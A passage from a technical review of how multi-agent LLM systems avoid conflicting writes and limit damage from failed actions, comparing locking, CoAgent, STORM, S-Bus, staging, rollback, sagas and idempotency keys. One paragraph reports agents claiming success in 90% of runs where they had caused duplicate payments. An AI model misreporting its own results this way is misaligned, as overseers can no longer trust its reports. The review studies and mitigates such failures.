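With locking, both agents took read locks at the start, and then each needed to write something the other had locked. This caused a deadlock, in which neither agent could continue until the other released its lock.

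The full test had ten pairs of tasks. Five came from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which has agents repair faults on a real cluster. Each pair ran ten times under each method with DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

| Method | Speed compared with working in turn | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 13% of trials ended correctly |
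| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of working in turn and 1.15 times the tokens |

These figures were measured under heavy conflict, because the researchers wrote the second task in each pair to clash with the first. The 13% is therefore not an estimate of how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary work. Locking and optimistic control would also do better on tasks that rarely overlap.

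### Notices instead of locks

CoAgent relies on the model's ability to judge whether a change matters and to correct only the affected work. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in a fixed order, such as A before B. The final result has to match that order.
2. When an agent reads something, the software returns the value as it should appear at that agent's place in the order, leaving out changes by later agents.
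3. Writes normally take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether its work needs correcting.
4. If two agents' writes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the software can undo the later agent's write, apply the earlier agent's, and then put the later one back.

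In the canary test, A's repair of geo triggered a notice to B. B reread geo and changed the canary's image with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. The rest of B's work was still valid. If B had come before A in the order, A would have received a notice about the new canary instead.

Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notices could continue forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent reacts to the other's changes, the numbers keep shrinking. With a fixed order, the earlier agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The later agent may first set *y* to 4, but when notified that *x* changed, it corrects *y* to 2 and stops.

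Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent delays these actions until every earlier agent has finished, so tasks with many of them gain little from running in parallel.

*CoAgent* includes a proof sketch that the final result is serializable, but the proof assumes that agents respond correctly to every notice, and they failed to do so in five of the 100 trials. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but unlike a lock's guarantee, this one would still depend on the model's judgement.

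The guarantee also applies only once all the agents have finished and dealt with their notices. The canary's image was wrong until B corrected it. This did no harm because the canary had no traffic, but another program could act on a wrong value before an agent repairs it.

CoAgent also assumes that every tool declares what it reads and writes, which an ordinary command line does not do. It therefore uses a separate agent, the ToolSmith, which builds such tools on request and can read the system but not change it. The ToolSmith built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks, and an agent using them solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with only a command line. These tasks did not involve agents competing for data, so the result supports the tools rather than the method of coordination.

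### The case for locking

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, recommends locking when wasting a model call is worse than losing an agent's contribution to contested data. Each of Khan's locks covers one operation, in which an agent reads data, reasons about it and writes a result. If another agent holds the lock, the software drops the new operation. The optimistic version lets both agents reason, then checks the data when they write.

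Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of method and workload. The table shows how many sessions contained a stale reading caused by another agent's write.

| Workload | No protection | Locking | Optimistic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| A planner hands a plan to an executor | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
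| Three agents handle a support ticket | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The three remaining failures occurred because the optimistic version checked what an agent had read only if the agent wrote something. It therefore missed agents that read an outdated ticket and passed on their decision without writing. A stricter version that also checks these agents would close this gap.

Khan's cost measurements do not support the recommendation well. On the support tickets, locking cost 62% more than no protection with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic control had no clear extra cost in the same comparison, though a more sensitive test found an 8% increase in tokens on one workload. Locking saves a model call only if the software gets the lock before calling the model, but Khan's implementation called the model anyway. With the shared document, both methods discarded the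 reviewer's contribution in every session.

These results seem to conflict with *CoAgent*, where optimistic control needed 1.83 times the tokens, but the difference is mainly in how often the agents clashed. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, Khan varied the amount of conflict and found that the extra tokens used by optimistic control were about

0.1% + 108% × *a*,

where *a* is the abort rate, a measure of how often the software rejected an agent's work. In other words, each rejection cost about one repeated model call. The extra cost stayed below 15% up to an abort rate of about 0.14. *CoAgent*'s tasks produced nearly one restart per trial, and each restart discarded an agent's whole task rather than a single operation.

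The locks also differed in scope. An agent that locks one record for one operation is much less likely to cause a deadlock than one that locks a whole cluster until its task ends.

### How often agents clash

It is unclear how much agents conflict in ordinary systems. Khan found no stale readings of this kind in 600 public records of multi-agent runs, mostly because few of those systems let agents read and change the same data. In a test modelled on published examples, such readings appeared in 90 of 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace and in none of the 500 where they did not.

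Many stale readings are harmless. Khan replaced the outdated value with the current one and checked whether the agents' decisions changed. The reviewer agent's decision changed in all 43 cases and an engineer agent's in 18 of 33, but the decision of an editor agent writing new text changed in none of 100 cases.

Existing products do have a simpler fault, in which one write erases another. In deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. When Khan asked four agents to add to a shared memory block in Letta, an agent platform, 18 of 24 additions were lost. An ordinary version check on the block would catch this fault.

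Even a single agent's tool calls can race with each other. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, runs all the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps that had to happen in order. With GPT-4o-mini, steps took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs, and in some cases live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The log still listed the calls in the right order. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rate may differ in practice.

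### Checking every file an agent has read

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which applies optimistic control to each edit instead of each task. A manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents, which all work in the same folder. STORM records the version of every file an engineer reads. When the engineer edits a file, STORM rejects the edit if that file, or any other file the engineer has read, has changed since the engineer read it.

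An engineer whose edit is rejected receives the current file, the changes to it, and a list of other outdated files. STORM then briefly reserves the file for that engineer, so that two engineers do not keep invalidating each other's edits. Engineers also leave short comments explaining the purpose of each change.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents write missing code until the project's tests pass. The table shows the average share of tests passed per project.

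| Model | One agent | Four agents with separate copies | STORM with four agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but it beat a single agent only with Sonnet. When all tests counted equally, which gives large projects more weight, STORM beat both with all three models, and Sonnet's score rose from 20.7% with one agent to 46.2% with STORM.

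STORM also had more resources than the single agent it was compared with. The single agent had 100 steps, while each of STORM's four engineers had 80 per task and the manager had 50. With Sonnet, STORM completed more of the work across the 16 projects, but it cost about $292 and took 13 hours, compared with $66 and six and a half hours for the single agent.

Much of the improvement came from the comments. Without them, Sonnet's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%. A system that only told engineers to stay out of each other's files scored 65.4%, so the version check may have added about five points, a small difference on 16 projects.

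STORM also rejects some safe edits, because it treats two engineers' changes to the same file as a conflict even when they change different functions. It cannot stop an engineer from changing files through the command line, but it can detect this afterwards. In many of the remaining failures, edits passed the check but did not work together, since a file can be up to date while two agents have incompatible plans for it.

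### Letting the server keep track

Khan's *S-Bus* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that share records through a web server. Each agent has its own record to write and can read the others. The server logs every record it sends to an agent, along with the version number, so the agent does not have to report what it read. When the agent writes, the server rejects the write if any other record in that agent's log has changed since the server sent it.

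For example, one agent may be writing a database migration while another changes the shared description of the database from PostgreSQL to SQLite. S-Bus rejects the migration because the first agent read the old description.

Khan tested this with four agents designing parts of a data pipeline. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes followed an outdated reading of another record, compared with none of 638 with the check. The agents received about 15 rejections per run, but every agent eventually completed at least one write.

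The test did not measure whether the designs improved. In another experiment, agents with separate programming roles produced coherent work in all 300 runs with the check and all 300 without it. When four agents wrote to one shared record, the final record contradicted itself slightly more often with the check (all 90 runs) than without it (77 of 90). Retrying let more agents add their contributions, but nothing reconciled those contributions.

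Heavy competition for one record also leads to many retries. If each attempt fails with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

1 − *c*^*k*.

With 16 agents competing, 85.6% of attempts failed. If attempts failed independently at that rate, an agent would have a 54% chance of succeeding within the default limit of five attempts, and would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance. Real conflicts often come in bursts, which would increase the number of attempts needed.

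The server's log also doesn't capture everything that influences an agent. Only 26.1% of the references to records in an agent's output came after the agent requested that record in the same step. Most of the others relied on something the agent had read earlier. Those earlier reads are still in the log if the server keeps it for the whole session, but the log never includes information the agent gets from another system.

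After a rejection, the agent also has to redo the affected reasoning. In one of Khan's tests, software fetched the latest record but did not make the model rewrite its answer, and the outcome was as bad as with no check.

A builder may not need S-Bus to get this protection. Khan built the same check on PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used data stores, and found no corrupted writes with either of them or with S-Bus in more than 800,000 attempts. S-Bus's main advantage is that it uses ordinary web requests to work out what each agent has read.

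### Choosing a method

These designs differ most in how much of an agent's work has to be consistent. STORM and S-Bus check one write at a time, while CoAgent requires the whole task to fit a single order. Per-write checks would probably miss the canary problem, because geo had not changed when B wrote and the three services had not changed when A wrote. S-Bus explicitly does not protect against new items appearing in a list.

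STORM, S-Bus and CoAgent also differ in how they determine whether a change matters. STORM and S-Bus reject a write after any change to the data they track, a predictable rule that sometimes blocks writes unnecessarily. CoAgent leaves the decision to the model, which saves work but allows occasional mistakes. None of these studies tested its design against the others. *Position* (2026), which urges builders to prioritize concurrency control, discusses the trade-off between correctness and cost only qualitatively.

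Running agents one after another is the safest default when time is not short. It was the cheapest and most accurate option in *CoAgent*'s tests, where running two agents in parallel with no coordination was only 1.5 times as fast. Parallel work is much more attractive when many agents work on separate records. In one of Khan's tests, 16 agents took 5.5 seconds in parallel and 99.1 seconds one after another.

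When agents do run together, the choice depends on how their work overlaps:

- **Separate records with shared reference material:** S-Bus, or the same check in an existing database, suits this arrangement. Conflicts should be rare enough for occasional retries to cost little.
- **A large program with many connections between files:** STORM is a reasonable choice, together with comments that explain each agent's changes. One agent may be better for a small or self-contained program. On one project, chardet, a single Sonnet agent passed 99.7% of the tests and STORM passed 22.1%.
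- **A live system that agents have to inspect broadly:** CoAgent suits this work if most changes can be undone and the tools declare what they touch. It should not be the only protection where even a brief wrong state could do harm.
- **Short operations on a few known records with frequent conflict:** Locking makes sense if the software gets the lock before it calls the model. Agents whose contributions all matter should wait for the lock, because dropping an operation loses its result.
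- **One document or decision that everyone has to change:** The agents should take turns, and each should read the latest version before starting.

One system may need several of these methods. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes choosing among them automatically, based on how the agents depend on one another, and suggests training a model to choose. Until such a system has been tested, a builder can start with optimistic control and record how often it rejects work. If rejections are frequent, dividing the tasks differently may help more than changing the method. In STORM's tests with eight engineers, the manager rejected more work when the tasks it had assigned overlapped.

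## Limiting the damage when a gap cannot be closed

Many outside services accept a write without letting the caller attach a condition, and even the browser monitors that Jiang and colleagues built leave a short gap. The builder then has to assume that some actions will go wrong and limit the harm they do. The options, from best to worst, are:

1. Hold the change back until a person or program has checked it.
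2. Make the change where software can restore the earlier state.
3. Follow a bad change with a second action that makes up for it.
4. Check the result afterwards and tell a person what went wrong.

An idempotency key stops a service from carrying out the same request twice, so it belongs on every write to a service that supports such keys.

### Holding changes back

The review of 290 misuse reports that Rashidi cites comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026). The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where they could tell whether the victim had recovered. They propose YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes, keeping them in a separate area until the user accepts them.

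YoloFS lets the agent see and test its changes as if they were real, but leaves the original files unchanged. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, since the agent cannot commit its own changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. When a deployment script deleted the source folder, for example, the agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal. The user could still have rejected these changes, but the test did not measure whether real users would notice them. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude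 Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

Staging can open its own check-use gap, because somebody may edit the original file while the agent's version awaits review. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that checks for such edits by keeping a copy of each file as the agent found it and comparing that copy with the live file before committing. The system merges edits that do not overlap. Because these edits can still conflict, it can also test the merged project before changing any real file.

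Staging files does not help once an agent has read a password or sent a message. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads files in sensitive places. For messages, software can hold back the request to send them.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them, but queues the email and tells the agent that it has done so. It sends the email only when the whole group of actions is ready to become final. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other bookings.

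They tested several methods on 500 runs in which something went wrong and the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

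Atomix detects that data the agent read is out of date only if the change went through Atomix. If a colleague edits a calendar directly, the queued email still goes out unless the builder adds a final check, which Atomix allows. When a task has two queued emails, the first may go out and the second may fail. Queuing also doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to the message before it can continue. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that commits or rolls back file changes and pending outside effects as one unit.

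### Snapshots and rollback

If a change has to take effect at once, the next best option is to make it inside a sandbox that software can restore to an earlier state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files together with the memory of its running programs, because restoring only the files would leave a program working from file contents that no longer exist.

DeltaBox is fast because it records only what has changed since the last snapshot. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the model, so it adds no noticeable delay. Rolling back takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds. On the same work, E2B, an existing sandbox, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to roll back. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox mainly for agents that try many approaches and backtrack, but it is also fast enough to take a snapshot before every risky command.

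A rollback cannot undo changes outside the sandbox. DeltaBox can repeat a harmless download after a rollback, but undoing a write to a remote database requires support from the service that hosts the database. Zhong and colleagues point out that even on the same machine, restoring a whole disk can erase work the user did in the meantime.

A rollback also needs a trigger. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the project folder before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command reports an error. Yan reports that the restore worked in all 20 failures tested, too few to rule out that it occasionally fails. The more serious problem is that a command based on a stale reading usually succeeds. If an agent deletes a file that somebody has just started to use, the deletion reports no error, so the sandbox discards the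 copy that could have restored the file.

Yan reports that copying the folder adds 14.5% overhead, but the time to install a package rose by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds.

### Compensating actions

When a change has already reached an outside service, the agent's software can try to make up for it with another request. For example, if an agent has rented a cloud server and a later step fails, the software shuts the server down. A series of steps that each have such a remedy is called a saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987.

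The builder should write a remedy for each step in advance, and the software should record it before the step runs, so that the model doesn't have to devise one after a failure. If a step fails, the software runs the remedies for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. *CoAgent*'s undo step uses the same idea to put agents' writes back in the right order.

A remedy rarely restores things exactly as they were. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer may notice a double charge before the refund arrives. Other people can act on the change before the remedy runs. No remedy can fully undo a sent email or a leaked password, which is why sagas did so badly in the email test.

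A write that corrects an earlier one can also rely on outdated data. Suppose an agent raises a price from $500 to $550 and a colleague then sets it to $600. Restoring the price to $500 would erase the colleague's change, so the corrective write needs its own version check where the service offers one. The correction can also fail, in which case the software has to alert a person to what still needs fixing.

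### When the reply gets lost

Suppose an agent asks a service to refund a customer £80. The service pays, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent sends the request again, the customer receives £160.

An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. The software attaches a unique label to the first request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result. For a change to an existing record, a condition that the change has not already happened can also prevent duplication. When Zheng and colleagues removed that condition in their simulator, about 4% of decisions became unsafe.

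Without a key, the agent can look for the refund before trying again. This works if the service has already paid, but the first request may still be on its way. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot rule out a second refund unless the request's delay has a known limit. If the first request never arrives, the agent can finish the task only by sending another. Suppose it does so within *T* seconds of the timeout, and the service takes up to *λ* seconds to show a new payment. If the first request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* seconds after the timeout, the agent gets no warning before it retries, and the customer receives two refunds.

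Li then tested agents on simulated services, with and without keys on every write. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models.

| What happened to the first request | Few services accept keys | Every write accepts a key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

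Better models help only when the reply to a write is lost. Six leading models repeated the write in just 0.5% of these runs, because they checked before retrying. But they caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice, since they saw no error.

Waiting before looking works well if the delay is short and known. With a delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs and made the average run last 50 minutes. When the software attached keys, 94% of runs gave the right result and the average run lasted 1.5 minutes.

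Keys prevent duplicates only if every attempt carries the same one. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the second. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) also found in *RetryBench* that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described an invalid key as a "candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time. As with version numbers, the software should create the key, store it and attach it to each attempt.

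Automatic retries in the agent's software are dangerous without keys, because they repeat the write before the model can check anything. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs with exactly the intended effects from 72% to 50%.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines keys with checking. After an unclear error, the software waits, looks for the intended result, and repeats the request with the same key only if the result is missing. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in another. This comparison favors the method because the unprotected agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 simulated runs. In a separate test, software that checked but never retried did about as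 well as the full method, producing duplicates in 20% of runs compared with 28% for the full method.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 without duplicates or leftover changes, while sagas and five other methods completed at most two each. Its advantage was largest when a call took effect but failed before returning a response. However, restoring a checkpoint and trying again completed 16 tasks, so this test does not show that Atomix recovers better than this simpler method. Atomix has a clearer advantage in holding back emails.

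An idempotency key does not reverse the first request's effect or show whether the action is still right. If the first refund request never arrived and the order has since changed, a retry will carry out an outdated decision. The software should check the conditions again before any retry. Services also keep keys for a limited time, so they may treat a very late retry as a new request.

### Checking the result afterwards

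An agent's own report is poor evidence that an action went well. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate. A separate check should compare the result with everything the action was meant to achieve. As Mansoor and colleagues point out, checking only that an invoice record exists would miss a write that stopped halfway, so the check must also cover the amount and status.

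Ordinary software can do this when the result is in a database. When the result is in a web page or a document, a model usually has to interpret it, and that model may make the same mistake as the agent. The three tasks in which Claude accepted the damage under YoloFS show that this can happen even when the model has a complete list of changes.

The overhead depends on how often the software checks. If a model call takes 5 to 15 seconds, checking each step of a twenty-step browser task adds roughly two to five minutes. Checking only after an unclear error adds far less. In Li's tests, software that did so used 8.6 tool calls per run, compared with 8.7 without the check. A reasonable compromise is to check with a model only after important actions, and with ordinary software wherever the result is in a record.

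A check cannot undo an action, so it is most useful while the action can still be rolled back or remedied. Agents also need a way to ask a person when they cannot find out what happened. In Li's tests, leading models caused fewer duplicates on services that offered no way to look up the result (13%) than on those that did (28% to 31%), because they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting an outdated answer.

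### Sorting tools by what can be undone

Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects by whether software can undo them and whether it can delay them. A simpler version for a builder has three classes:

| Class | Test | Examples | How to run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Software can restore the earlier state before anyone outside relies on the change | Editing project files, installing a package in a sandbox | Stage it, or take a snapshot first |
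| Compensable | A tested second action makes up for most of the harm | Booking a hotel, renting a server, charging a card | Record the remedy first and attach a key |
| Irreversible | Neither of these is true | Sending an email, publishing data, reading a secret | Hold it until last, check its conditions again, and ask for approval if the harm could be serious |

The builder should classify each call by its effects rather than by the tool's name. Updating a calendar entry is irreversible if the calendar emails every guest, even though it may look reversible. If the builder is unsure of the class, the stricter one is safer. In the Atomix test, a wrong label caused 300 of 500 unwanted emails to go out.
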